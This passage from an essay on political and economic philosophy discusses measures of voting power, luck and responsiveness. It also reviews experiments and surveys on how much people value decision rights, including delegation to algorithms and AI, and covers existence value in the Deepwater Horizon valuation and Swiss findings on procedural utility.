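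A voter's average success can also hide a difference she cares about, between how often she succeeds when she votes yes and when she votes no. Under a unanimity rule with ten voters and all voting patterns equally likely, someone who votes no always gets her way, while someone who votes yes gets her way only once in 512 votes. With more than two options, having more votes can make a person worse off. Hörner and colleagues note that under any rule that elects the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, when there is one, voters sometimes do strictly better by not casting all their votes.

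### Getting one's way without deciding anything

Suppose the three sisters always vote alike. Each then has a success of 1 and a decisiveness of 0, because if one of them had switched, she would have lost by two votes to one. Their success is entirely luck in Laruelle and Valenciano's sense. The Dubey-Shapley relation would instead give each sister a decisiveness of 1.

The sisters have influence over the cottage as a group, since any two of them, or all three, could have changed the result by voting the other way. Individual influence is the difference one person makes by changing while the others stay as they are, and collective influence is the difference several people make by changing together. Each sister's individual influence is zero, so adding up the three doesn't give their collective influence. Deciding everything together also doesn't give Ana a way to get what she wants if her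 sisters come to disagree with her.

Someone can also have high success without belonging to a group that decides anything. A man with no vote in a dictatorship may find that the dictator's decisions match his wishes nine times in ten. If we count his wishes as votes with no weight, his success is 0.9 and his decisiveness is 0.

Van den Brink and Steffen would say that he has satisfaction rather than success. In their terms, a person is successful when her action matches the outcome and satisfied when her preference matches it. The man took no action, so he can be satisfied but not successful. In an ordinary vote, where everyone votes at once for what they want, the two always coincide. For other cases, they divide satisfaction into three parts:

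satisfaction = power + action luck + brute good luck

Here power means the probability that changing one's action would change the outcome. Action luck is getting what one acted for when the action wasn't needed, and brute good luck is getting what one wanted without acting at all. In an example of brute good luck, a man lying on a beach wishes he were rich, and a passing seagull drops a diamond into his lap.

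Brute good luck also occurs in ordinary organizations. Suppose a proposal passes through three managers in turn and dies as soon as one of them says no. Each is equally likely to favour or oppose it. The last manager sees only the quarter of proposals that the other two have approved, and she always gets her way on these. The other three quarters die before they reach her, and she would have opposed half of them. Her satisfaction is therefore 1/4 from power and 3/8 from brute good luck, or 5/8 in all.

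### Responsiveness

*Voting in the European Union* describes a common way to calculate influence from success. If all patterns of votes are equally likely, even a voter with no weight is on the winning side half the time, so we can measure influence by how far a person's success exceeds one half. This measure fails for the man under the dictator, whose success exceeds one half by 0.4 even though he has no influence.

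A better measure would depend on what would happen if his preference were different. For two outcomes, A and B, define a person's responsiveness as

R = P(A | do(she prefers A)) − P(A | do(she prefers B))

The "do" notation comes from the study of causes. It means that we set her preference to A or B ourselves, without changing its causes or anything else that doesn't depend on it. Anything that does depend on her preference, such as how she votes or what she persuades her friends to do, can change. R is 1 if the outcome always follows her preference, 0 if her preference makes no difference, and negative if officials spitefully do the opposite of what she wants.

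*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) credits earlier research on voting power by Stefan Napel and others, which defined a person's power over an outcome as how sensitive the outcome is to a "tremble" in her preferences.

We could instead use observed frequencies, subtracting how often A happens when the person prefers B from how often it happens when she prefers A. The following table compares this difference with responsiveness in several versions of the cases above, assuming that each person is equally likely to prefer A or B.

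| Case | Success | Decisiveness | Observed difference | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent voters | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three sisters vote alike because of their upbringing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three sisters vote alike because two of them copy Ana (figures for Ana) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A dictator happens to agree with a man nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A dictator finds out what the man wants and does it nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

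The two dictators leave identical records, so someone who knew every wish the man had and every decision the dictator made could not tell which dictator the man lived under. To find out, we would have to change only what the man wanted and see whether the decisions changed, or learn how the dictator decides.

The two rows for the sisters show that decisiveness can miss influence as well. When Ana's sisters copy her vote, she determines what happens to the cottage. Her decisiveness is still 0 because the definition holds the other votes fixed, even though they depend on hers.

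In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) explain why correlation is a bad guide to what would have happened. Two newspapers may always report the same scandals, but if one decided to stay silent, the other would still report them. Jones prays for rain only on mornings when he has read that rain is likely. It usually rains after he prays and stays dry when he doesn't, but he can't make it rain. We would wrongly credit him with that power if we reasoned that, had he not prayed, the forecast must have been for dry weather, and so it would have stayed dry. Philosophers call this reasoning "backtracking" because it changes the past to explain an imagined change in the present.

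Publicity campaigns that persuade residents to support what a council has already decided can mislead us in the same way, because they produce a perfect correlation between preferences and decisions even though responsiveness is 0.

For decisions with more than two possible outcomes, Basteck and Lojkine describe a person's influence by her "menu", the set of outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stayed the same. In a vote where everyone agrees, each person's menu contains only the outcome she wants.

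They also prove a theorem that limits how far satisfaction and influence can diverge. It compares procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, and assumes that any outcome that matters to a person could be her favourite. One procedure gives her a result she likes at least as much as the other's, whatever she and everyone else prefer, if and only if her menu under the first always includes everything on her menu under the second. If the first menu lacked an outcome that was on the second, she would do worse under the first procedure whenever that outcome was her favourite.

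How much this matters to a resident whose officials merely agree with her depends partly on whether her preferences or theirs are likely to change.

### Does a permanent minority lack power or only luck?

Ingham and Kolodny imagine a country with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters. It regularly votes on white supremacy, with all the white voters in favor and all the black voters against. Every white voter has a success of 1 and every black voter a success of 0, but nobody's vote is ever crucial, so everyone's decisiveness is 0. By Barry's equation, the white voters are lucky and the black voters are not, which seems an inadequate description of what is wrong.

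Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that the majoritarian view of democracy overlooks "the power of numbers". He thinks a person has more power when others are disposed to act with her to get what she wants, even if she has no power over them. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, a summary of his argument from The Journal of Politics, names Black people in the United States and French speakers in Canada as permanent minorities who would have less voting power than others if their votes merely had equal weight.

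*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) sets out the measure his argument uses, which gives people partial credit for votes that weren't strictly needed. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that this measure is a voter's expected degree of efficacy, whereas the Banzhaf index is the probability that the voter is decisive.

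Suppose four members of a five-person committee, including Dana, vote yes, and the majority decides. If any of the other three had switched, Dana's vote would have been crucial, which scores 1. If she had switched, she would have been on the losing side, which scores 0. Her efficacy is the average over these four possible switches, 3/4. When all five vote yes, her efficacy is 3/5.

Ingham and Kolodny reply that partial credit doesn't make the white voter more powerful. He gets some credit for voting yes, but a black voter who voted yes would join the same large majority and get almost exactly the same credit. Neither gets any for voting no. To find a real difference, we would have to suppose that if one white voter had voted no, the others would have done so as well. Someone might defend this by backtracking again, saying that the same social forces shape them all, so he would have voted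 no only if those forces had been different.

Ingham and Kolodny illustrate the problem with the example of a boss who threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, so nobody votes for it. If we reason that a worker would have voted for the union only if the boss had never made the threat, we must also conclude that if she had voted for it, everyone else would have too, and that she therefore has the power to help bring the union about. Ingham and Kolodny think it would be a cruel joke for the boss to say this.

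They also show that someone who is usually in the minority can have more power than someone who is usually in the majority. Suppose a woman sits on a committee of five. Two members always oppose her, and the other two vote together, siding with her a quarter of the time. She wins only those votes, always by three to two, so her success and decisiveness are both 1/4. Each of her two opponents wins the other three quarters, always by four to one, so his success is 3/4. His decisiveness is 0 because he could never change a result by switching sides. Abizadeh's scores for partial efficacy give the same ranking if we avoid backtracking.

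Abizadeh doesn't think democratic equality requires extra voting power for libertarians or Bolsheviks merely because others always outvote them, so he defines a persistent minority by its members' social position, such as their language, race or class. Ingham and Kolodny answer that backtracking is no less plausible for Bolsheviks. If a million people vote as their party leaders tell them, and two million always vote against whatever those leaders want, a follower who voted differently would presumably have received different instructions and would still have lost.

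Ingham and Kolodny have a stronger argument about individual power than Abizadeh. If a voter's allies would follow her to the other side, she has influence over them, but Abizadeh says his thesis doesn't require such influence. Otherwise, their agreement makes her more successful but no more able to affect the result.

But the black voters can still complain on other grounds. Ingham and Kolodny mention that these voters' preferences go unsatisfied in vote after vote, that the resulting policies oppress them, and that white voters have more power as a group. The difference in group power can be stated in terms of responsiveness, since the result would change if all the white voters wanted something different, but not if all the black voters did. The complaints about unsatisfied preferences and oppression don't depend on any difference in power, and would be just as serious if a dictator imposed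 the same policies on everyone.

### Systematic luck

The political scientist Keith Dowding applied Barry's idea to classes of people. He calls a group systematically lucky if, "because of the way society is structured", its members get what they want without having to act. Owners of capital are his main example. Elected governments think about the next election, which discourages them from attempting a long transition to socialism. Capitalists therefore keep the economic system they prefer even if they do nothing to defend it. Dowding thinks they may also be powerful, and that we could test this by seeing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

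Dowding wants to avoid what he calls the "blame fallacy", inferring from some people's powerlessness that powerful people are stopping them. Workers or tenants may fail to get what they want because they find it hard to organize, even when nobody is stopping them. He returned to these collective action problems in *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, a reply to commentators on a new edition of his book.

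Lukes and Haglund object that "luck" means chance or fortune, which can't explain why the same people keep getting what they want. They also think Barry and Dowding tie power too closely to deliberate action. Investors constrain governments just by deciding where to put their money, even if they aren't trying to influence anyone, because a government's chances of re-election depend on the economy. People may also find it hard to organize because of the power others have, as when weak labour laws in the United States let companies punish workers who try to form a union. Lukes and Haglund point to Scandinavia as evidence that political choices affect how much power capitalists have.

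Responsiveness helps with part of this disagreement, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone tries to affect policy. Suppose investors, who now prefer low taxes, came to prefer higher taxes and better public services, and would invest more in countries that had them. If governments would then raise taxes to attract investment, investors have influence over tax policy, even if none of them has ever spoken to a politician. If governments would keep taxes low anyway because voters dislike high taxes, investors are only lucky that taxes are low. We have to imagine changing the preferences of investors as a group, since changing one investor's would hardly matter.

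Lukes and Haglund's complaint about history is harder to answer in this way. Suppose landowners once wrote a ban on land taxes into a constitution that nobody can now amend. Their great-grandchildren also want no land tax, but there would be none even if they wanted one. Their responsiveness is zero, which correctly measures their influence today. But calling them merely lucky leaves out their ancestors' influence, which explains why the law suits them.

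Power can also affect what people want. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of mining in the Appalachians, where miners who had once fought the mine owners came to acquiesce. If a miner has given up wanting a union, he gets what he wants when there isn't one, so his success is high. To detect the owners' influence over him, we would have to treat his preference as an outcome too, and find out whether he would want a union if the owners had wanted him to have one.

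## Laboratory experiments on the value of control

Decisiveness and responsiveness measure how much difference a person makes, but not how much she cares about making it. Ana may treasure her vote on the cottage or find it a nuisance. Economists have tried to measure how much people care about deciding by putting a price on decisions. The main difficulty is that people usually also value a decision for its results. Someone who manages her own savings may enjoy it, or she may just think she picks better investments than a manager would. To measure the value of control itself, an experimenter has to work out what a decision is worth for its results and then see whether people demand more than that to give it up.

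### A price for handing over a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired students in Zurich as a "principal" and an "agent". Whoever held the decision right picked one of two projects and chose how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more and made success more likely. The principal held the right at first. She made her own choices and also set the minimum effort the agent had to choose for her to let him decide instead. The agent chose his effort without knowing this minimum. If he reached it, his choices counted, and otherwise hers did.

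Suppose a principal who decides for herself has a 60 per cent chance of getting 180 points and otherwise gets 80, after paying for her effort, which averages 140 points. If the agent decides, she pays for no effort and gets 190 points if his project succeeds and 100 if it fails. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would let him decide whenever his chance of success was above about 44 per cent. If she lets him decide only when that chance is at least 70 per cent, she will turn down gambles worth up to almost 163 points on average to keep one worth 140.

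She might do this because of her attitude to risk, since the two gambles aren't equally risky. So in a second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues presented both gambles as plain lotteries, with nobody deciding anything, and found the sure amount each principal considered as good as each lottery. If our principal would swap her own lottery for a sure 132 points and the agent's for a sure 154, she valued the decision at 22 points beyond its payoffs. On average, the sure amount for the agent's lottery was 16.7 per cent higher than for the principal's own. A large majority of principals put some such value on deciding, and the value rose with the stakes.

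The design deals well with two rival explanations, overconfidence and risk attitudes. Overconfidence should have little effect, because the chance of success depends on the effort chosen and not on anyone's skill. Risk attitudes affect both lotteries, and each principal's answers are compared only with her own other answers. The principal also doesn't need to guess how hard the agent will work, because her minimum applies whatever he does.

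When the principal gives up her own decision, she also submits to someone else's, so the 16.7 per cent could reflect either the value she places on deciding for herself or a dislike of depending on others. Her decision also affected what the agent earned, and she may have liked having that power.

### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, studied how people choose between betting on their own performance and betting on someone else's. A 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues describes the design and reports results from 108 participants, largely students at the University of Delaware. Each participant had ten logic puzzles to solve and an anonymous partner with ten different ones. In the main version, a participant first saw each of the twenty puzzles for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person assigned to it would solve it. She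 then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she solved a particular puzzle, and the other paid $20 if her partner solved a different one. When choosing, she could see her estimates but not the puzzles.

Risk attitudes shouldn't affect the choice, because both bets pay $20 or nothing and anyone who wants the $20 should take the bet that is more likely to pay. Overconfidence can affect it, but the researchers could measure it. People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would bet on themselves half the time. Based on their own estimates, participants should have done so in 56.3 per cent of choices, but they did so in 59.9 per cent. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over one half, and the researchers attribute the rest to a preference for control. The published version reports a wider gap, with participants betting on themselves in 64.9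 per cent of choices against a predicted 56.4.

Participants were less willing to bet on themselves when doing so would cost them more. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 53.8 per cent that their estimates implied. When the estimates differed by more than twenty points, they almost always took the better bet.

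Participants gave up an average of between $0.62 and $1.19 in expected earnings to bet on themselves, or 8 to 15 per cent of what the bets typically earned. The range reflects two ways of interpreting the same choices. Suppose a woman bets on herself when the chances are equal and on her partner when his chance is twenty points better. She might be willing to give up anywhere from zero to twenty points to bet on herself. The higher estimate assumes ten, while the lower assumes zero because she never knowingly took the worse bet. Under the lower estimate's assumption, of the 69 people whose choices fitted a stable value for control, 18 would pay for control, 6 would pay to avoid it and 45 would pay for neither. Even so, of the 26 people in this last group who faced at least one exact tie, 19 bet on themselves every time.

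People might also avoid betting on a stranger because they know little about him. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling some participants more about their partner. One group saw how confident the partner was of solving the puzzle. A second group also saw his score on an earlier quiz and how many people had solved the same puzzle in previous sessions. If ignorance explained the premium, it should have been smaller in the groups that knew more.

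The two measures gave conflicting results. Across all choices, the excess of bets on oneself fell from 4.4 percentage points in the basic version to 0.4 in the version with the most information. But the average probability of winning that a person would give up to bet on themselves rose from 4.1 to 7.7 points on the more generous reading, and from 1.8 to 5.8 on the stricter one. The researchers trace the conflict to a few participants in the best-informed group who kept betting on their partners even when this lowered their chance of winning, one of them six times. They conclude that the premium is distinct from a dislike of uncertain odds. I think this is plausible but not established, because that group had only 26 people.

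In this experiment, "control" has the unusual meaning of having one's payment depend on one's own answer. A participant who bets on her partner gives up only that, since she has still made a decision. A participant who pays for control is therefore paying for something closer to achievement, in the sense of getting a result through her own efforts, than to a right to decide.

Money won through someone else can still satisfy a person's preference for money. Participants readily bet on their partners when the partner was much more likely to succeed, which would make no sense if such winnings didn't give them what they wanted. A woman who wants $20 and gets it because a stranger solved a puzzle has the $20 she wanted. If she would have given up a dollar of expected earnings to win it herself, she also has a process preference, and only that preference is frustrated.

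Owens and colleagues also conclude that someone who knowingly gives up money to rely on herself is much less clearly worse off than someone who loses money because she overrates herself.

### Wanting to decide and wanting to be left alone

Both experiments leave it open whether people like to be in charge or dislike having someone else in charge. A third arrangement, in which a die decides, would help to separate these two motives. Someone who wants to decide should dislike the die about as much as another person's decision, while someone who objects only to other people's interference should be content with the die.

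The economists Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel found evidence of the second attitude in 2014. According to *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, their participants were "interference-averse", meaning that they preferred other people not to affect their payoffs. This preference resembles Pettit's complaint about the generous ruler, whose subjects do well but depend on his will. Someone who has it could be happy for the weather to decide whether her picnic goes ahead, but resent her brother-in-law for making the same decision.

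Meemann's 2023 doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights*, reports more mixed results. In her two-stage experiment, people valued decision rights beyond their usefulness, by an amount that depended on the stakes, the risk and whether they stood to gain or lose. People with a stronger preference for self-determination tended to value decision rights more. A stronger preference for non-interference was associated with valuing them more only when people faced losses, and a dislike of paternalism had no significant association with how much people valued them. These correlations are weaker evidence about motives than an experiment that changes who or what decides, but they make it unlikely that a single motive explains all of the extra value.

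The averages also obscure the fact that some people would rather not choose. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp used a new method to measure how much people value choosing when it brings them no practical benefit. A majority valued it, but a substantial minority were averse to it. When other people choose the outcome that someone in this minority wants, two of that person's preferences may be met, one for the outcome and one for not having to choose it.

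### Algorithm aversion and what came after it

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, even ones that outperform human judgement. They later found that people were much more willing to use a forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) replicated the second finding with 180 participants. When people could adjust a model's predictions, 73.9 per cent chose to rely on it, compared with 51.1 per cent when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to help. When the model was transparent, 63.9 per cent chose to rely on it, compared with 60.2 per cent when it was opaque.

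The difference between 73.9 and 51.1 per cent may reflect participants' belief that their adjustments would improve the predictions, rather than a taste for control. Owens and colleagues measured this overconfidence, but a choice between models doesn't separate it from a taste for control.

Later studies have found that aversion to algorithms is far from universal. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews research in which people resist algorithms in some contexts and favour them in others. Experts in a field tend to be more averse, and more educated people less so.

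People's willingness to delegate also depends on how much of the decision they hand over. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants played competing sellers and could adopt a pricing algorithm, which they did often at first but less in later rounds. They adopted it more often when it only recommended a price than when it set the price itself. This too has a practical explanation, because a seller who only receives a recommendation can still undercut her rival.

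*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a similar pattern in negotiations between several parties. Participants preferred an AI adviser they could overrule to an AI delegate that negotiated for them, although the delegate got better results. Those who preferred the adviser mostly said they wanted to keep full control. The researchers didn't measure the psychological needs that might explain these answers, so the evidence for this explanation is what participants wrote about themselves.

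*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to isolating control. Its 116 participants worked in a shared space with an AI partner, and could adjust the behaviour of some partners but not others. With the partners' objective performance held constant, participants judged the adjustable ones more predictable, more effective and more enjoyable to work with. Participants gave up nothing by rating a partner favourably, so the ratings don't measure what they would give up for the controls.

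### Handing a decision to a machine or to a person

Many of these experiments compare an algorithm with a person's own judgement, so they can't distinguish a dislike of algorithms from a dislike of delegating to anybody. To tell the two apart, researchers have to offer a human delegate as well.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) report two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They compared the same participants' willingness to delegate to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the delegates performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent distrust of AI may largely be a general preference for making one's own decisions.

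If that preference is partly a dislike of other people's interference, people might object less to a machine than to a person. That would fit the result, but so would a belief that machines are better at hiring and forecasting.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the same ordering for a moral decision. They had predicted this, although earlier research had found people especially averse to letting AI make moral decisions. Participants chose between two real donations. The default was $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Participants could instead delegate the choice to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group.

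In the first study, with 800 participants, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 per cent when it was a human. In the second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

The researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, to imitate the choices of participants who decided for themselves. Participants didn't know this. In the first study, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI explained that it would make a better decision, while hardly anyone said this of the human. Those who delegated to a human more often said they wanted to hand over responsibility, though there were fewer than thirty of them.

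Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief in the AI's better judgement was partly an excuse. In the second study, they told some participants that the decision was hypothetical and no donation would follow. Delegation to the AI was higher when the decision was real (29.7 per cent) than when it was hypothetical (25.9 per cent). Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its abilities higher when the decision was real, at 2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale. This suggests that some people convinced themselves to trust the AI because they wanted to avoid the choice, but the difference in ratings is small. Delegation to a human was lower in real decisions (15.9 per cent) than in hypothetical ones (20.7 per cent), which the researchers had not predicted.

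These results suggest that people are more willing to delegate a decision to an AI than to another person. Hüholt and Szech didn't measure this difference in money, because they counted how many people delegated and charged nothing for keeping the decision. A participant who kept it may have valued choosing for its own sake, or may just have preferred the vitamins to the net.

Participants knew that if they delegated, they would never learn which charity had been chosen. Suppose a woman wanted a child somewhere to be better protected, but didn't want to weigh one child against seven herself. She delegated, and hers was one of the donations the researchers paid. Both of her preferences were satisfied, though the only thing she controlled was whether to choose. Choosing the charity herself would have frustrated the second preference.

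## Surveys on outcomes and processes people do not control

Experimenters can let people choose between betting on themselves and betting on a partner, but they can't let people choose whether an oil spill happens, so researchers mostly have to ask people how much they care about such outcomes. Economists ask what people would pay for outcomes they will neither use nor bring about. Other surveys study how decisions are made. Some compare the life satisfaction of residents who can vote with that of residents who can't, and others ask people how much say they want over AI.

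### Paying for a place one will never visit

In the first half of the twentieth century, economists who studied natural resources thought of them as things to use. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, places these economists with Gifford Pinchot, who wanted to conserve nature for human purposes, against John Muir, who wanted to protect it for its own sake. In 1967, the economist John Krutilla argued that economics could accommodate both views. He thought that a preference for keeping a canyon wild rather than damming it is as economic as a preference for electricity, because either choice means giving something up.

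Krutilla's "Conservation Reconsidered" introduced what economists now call existence value, the value people place on a thing's existence apart from any use they make of it. He wrote that preserving a scenic wonder or a fragile ecosystem could be "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". According to Resources' *"Conservation Reconsidered" Turns 50* (2017), most economists remember the paper for its list of reasons people value the environment, including existence.

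To put a number on existence value, economists use willingness to pay, the most that a household would give up to get a change. Let U(y, q) stand for how highly a household ranks having income y while the environment is in state q. Its willingness to pay for an improvement from q₀ to q₁ is the amount W for which

U(y − W, q₁) = U(y, q₀)

A household that pays exactly W for the improvement is, by its own ranking, as well off as if nothing had changed. The formula has no term for who brings about the improvement, so a household can be willing to pay a lot for one it could never achieve itself.

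Economists add these amounts up to measure a project's total benefit, but the total depends on how much money people have. If a nurse and a banker care equally about a coastline, but giving up $50 hurts the nurse as much as giving up $500 hurts the banker, the banker's preference counts ten times as much. Hausman and McPherson would also treat a large W as poor evidence that the household itself benefits, as with the household that would pay to protect a distant forest.

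### The Deepwater Horizon survey

Nobody sells the survival of dolphins, so economists can't learn from purchases what people would pay for it. They instead use contingent valuation, in which they describe a possible change to people and ask about paying for it. BP's Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the largest maritime oil spill in American history, led to an unusually careful study of this kind. The spill cost the fishing and tourism industries money. Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) explains that it might also have been a loss to people who had never been to the Gulf of Mexico and probably never would go.

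Richard Bishop and 19 co-authors spent more than three years designing and testing the questionnaire for the government bodies responsible for the Gulf's natural resources, and published the results in *Science* in 2017. Between October 2013 and July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers visited a random sample of American households and completed 3,656 interviews, a response rate of 48 per cent.

The interviewers described the Gulf before the accident, the cause of the spill and the harm it had done. They said that another spill would happen within 15 years, and described a programme that would prevent the harm. Each respondent then voted for or against the programme at a one-time household tax, which the researchers had randomly set at $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435. Some respondents heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about injuries to bottlenose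 dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| Vote for the programme | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set of injuries | 52.2% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Larger set of injuries | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

A yes at $65 means only that the household would pay at least $65, so Bishop and colleagues estimated a lower bound for the average. One can come close to their figure by assuming that each household would pay no more than the highest of the five taxes it would accept. For the larger set, 28.1 per cent would accept $435, another 6.5 per cent would accept $265 but not $435, and so on down the scale:

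(0.281 × 435) + (0.065 × 265) + (0.034 × 135) + (0.108 × 65) + (0.089 × 15) ≈ $152

The published estimate is $153. Multiplied by about 112.6 million households, it comes to $17.2 billion.

About four fifths of the $152 comes from the households that would pay $435. Most households would pay much less, and a tax of $153 on everyone would have lost a vote badly, since only 38 per cent supported the programme at $135. Adding up willingness to pay can therefore favour a programme that most people would reject if everyone had to pay the average, because the sum gives more weight to people who care more or are richer, while a vote counts everyone equally.

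The $17.2 billion also covers more than existence value. American law required an estimate of the total value lost, including the value to people who fish in the Gulf or visit its beaches, and the respondents included such people.

### What the respondents may have been buying

Critics object that nobody in such a survey has to pay. Bishop and colleagues responded by trying to make respondents believe that their answers mattered. The US Department of Commerce sent each household a letter about the survey's importance for policy, and respondents read in the questionnaire that the government had not yet decided about the programme and would need new taxes to fund it. A respondent who thinks that her vote might affect the decision, and that she would then have to pay, has nothing to gain by misreporting her preference. If the programme is worth $100 to her, for example, she does best to vote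 yes when the tax is $65 and no when it is $135.

This argument works however small the chance is, but when the chance is tiny, a careless answer costs the respondent very little. If she thinks her vote has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the matter, a yes at $435 costs her less than half a cent on average. She has a reason to answer truthfully but little reason to think hard first. The design is also odd for a study of outcomes people can't control, because it relies on persuading them that they have a little influence. It is unclear whether they had any. BP's 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but the decisions behind that figure are confidential.

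Critics also say that people's answers barely change with how much good the programme would do. In the Deepwater survey, the larger set of injuries raised the average by about 12 per cent, from $136 to $153, and more people supported the programme at every tax level. The researchers' statistical tests confirmed that support rose with the amount of harm prevented. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two averages have standard errors of $6.34 and $6.87, so the $17 difference has a standard error of roughly $9.

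It is hard to say how large the increase ought to have been. The economic theory that Bishop and colleagues used predicts only that people who care about the Gulf will value a programme more if it prevents more harm. A person who mainly wants the Gulf to be healthy might get most of what she wants from saving the marshes and birds. But we would also expect a small increase if people had a rough idea of what they give to a good cause and paid little attention to the details.

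The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested in 1992 that people in these surveys may be buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling that comes from contributing. If they are right, the surveys are much weaker evidence of preferences for outcomes beyond people's control.

Suppose a woman in Ohio votes for the programme at $65, and then the oil companies agree to pay for all of it. If she wanted the wildlife to be safe, she gets what she wanted without contributing anything and keeps her $65. If she wanted to contribute, the companies have taken away her chance. In that case she had a process preference, though it looked like a preference about the Gulf, and the Gulf's recovery doesn't satisfy it.

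The fall in support as the tax rises doesn't show which of these she wanted, because people would presumably also buy less moral satisfaction if it cost more. A compulsory tax may give people less to feel proud of than a voluntary donation, although voting yes might be enough to make them feel good. The dolphins and turtles are better evidence, because they should matter more to someone who wants the wildlife to be safe than to someone who just wants to contribute. The increase of 12 per cent suggests that some respondents cared about the outcome, but people might also feel better about contributing to a bigger cause.

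No question about money can fully separate the two motives, because asking people what they would pay for an outcome also gives them a way to contribute to it. Researchers could instead ask people to rank two futures in which they pay nothing, one with a clean Gulf and one without. Almost everyone would presumably prefer the clean Gulf, but their answers wouldn't show how strongly they prefer it.

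### Swiss voters and their foreign neighbours

Willingness to pay measures how people rank outcomes. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, economists then at the University of Zurich, studied whether people also benefit from having a say in decisions, whatever the result. They call this benefit procedural utility, and they measured it through people's reports of how satisfied they are with their lives. These reports reflect whether people judge their lives to be going well, which isn't the same as whether their preferences are met.

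Switzerland suits the question because its 26 cantons, which are like states, give their citizens different amounts of direct power. Citizens can propose changes to a canton's laws or constitution and force a referendum on new laws or spending, but the number of signatures they need and the time they have to collect them vary by canton. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, the economists Frey and Stutzer (2000) reported that people were more satisfied in cantons with more direct democracy. They offered two explanations: policies there were closer to what voters wanted, and people valued taking part.

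*Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) compared Swiss citizens with foreigners living in the same cantons to separate these explanations. Foreigners live under the same policies but can't vote on them. If direct democracy helps people only by producing better policies, it should help both groups equally, and any extra gain for citizens would come from having a say.

The study used more than 6,000 interviews from 1992 to 1994, in which people rated their satisfaction with life as a whole on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.2. Citizens were more satisfied than foreigners everywhere, but the gap was 0.55 points in cantons with weak participation rights and 0.80 in cantons with strong ones. The difference, 0.25 points, is the raw estimate of what citizens gain from stronger rights.

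The result held up when Frey and Stutzer adjusted for age, health, income, employment, language, club membership and city residence. Each extra point on their six-point index of participation rights was associated with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who were completely satisfied. The rise was 2.3 percentage points smaller among foreigners, so Frey and Stutzer attribute about two thirds of the benefit to procedure and one third to better policies. The procedural part of the difference between Geneva, which had the weakest rights, and Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest, was 9.1 percentage points. By comparison, moving from the lowest income group to the highest was associated with a rise of 6.5 points.

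This interpretation depends on citizens and foreigners gaining equally from the policies themselves, which they might not. Suppose most citizens want better mountain roads and most foreigners want more language classes. Stronger referendum rights would shift spending towards the roads, so citizens would gain more even though both groups lived under the same policies. The extra gain would come from citizens getting the results they wanted more often, not from the procedure itself.

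Frey and Stutzer recognise that their method needs this assumption, and point out that national law sets most of foreigners' economic rights and that earlier research found little sign of Swiss majorities tyrannising minorities. This reasonably addresses the concern that cantons discriminate against foreigners, but citizens and foreigners can want different things even when neither group mistreats the other.

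The comparison may also reflect both what citizens gain from having a vote and what foreigners lose by not having one. Foreigners could feel more excluded where their neighbours vote often. In the raw data, foreigners were about equally satisfied in both kinds of canton, which could mean that direct democracy had no effect on their satisfaction or that better policies made up for a stronger feeling of exclusion.

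Nobody assigned participation rights to cantons at random, either. Cantons where people trust one another may have adopted stronger rights because their citizens were already content to govern together. Frey and Stutzer's controls for language and club membership address some of these explanations but can't rule out all of them, and 26 cantons is a small number for drawing conclusions about institutions.

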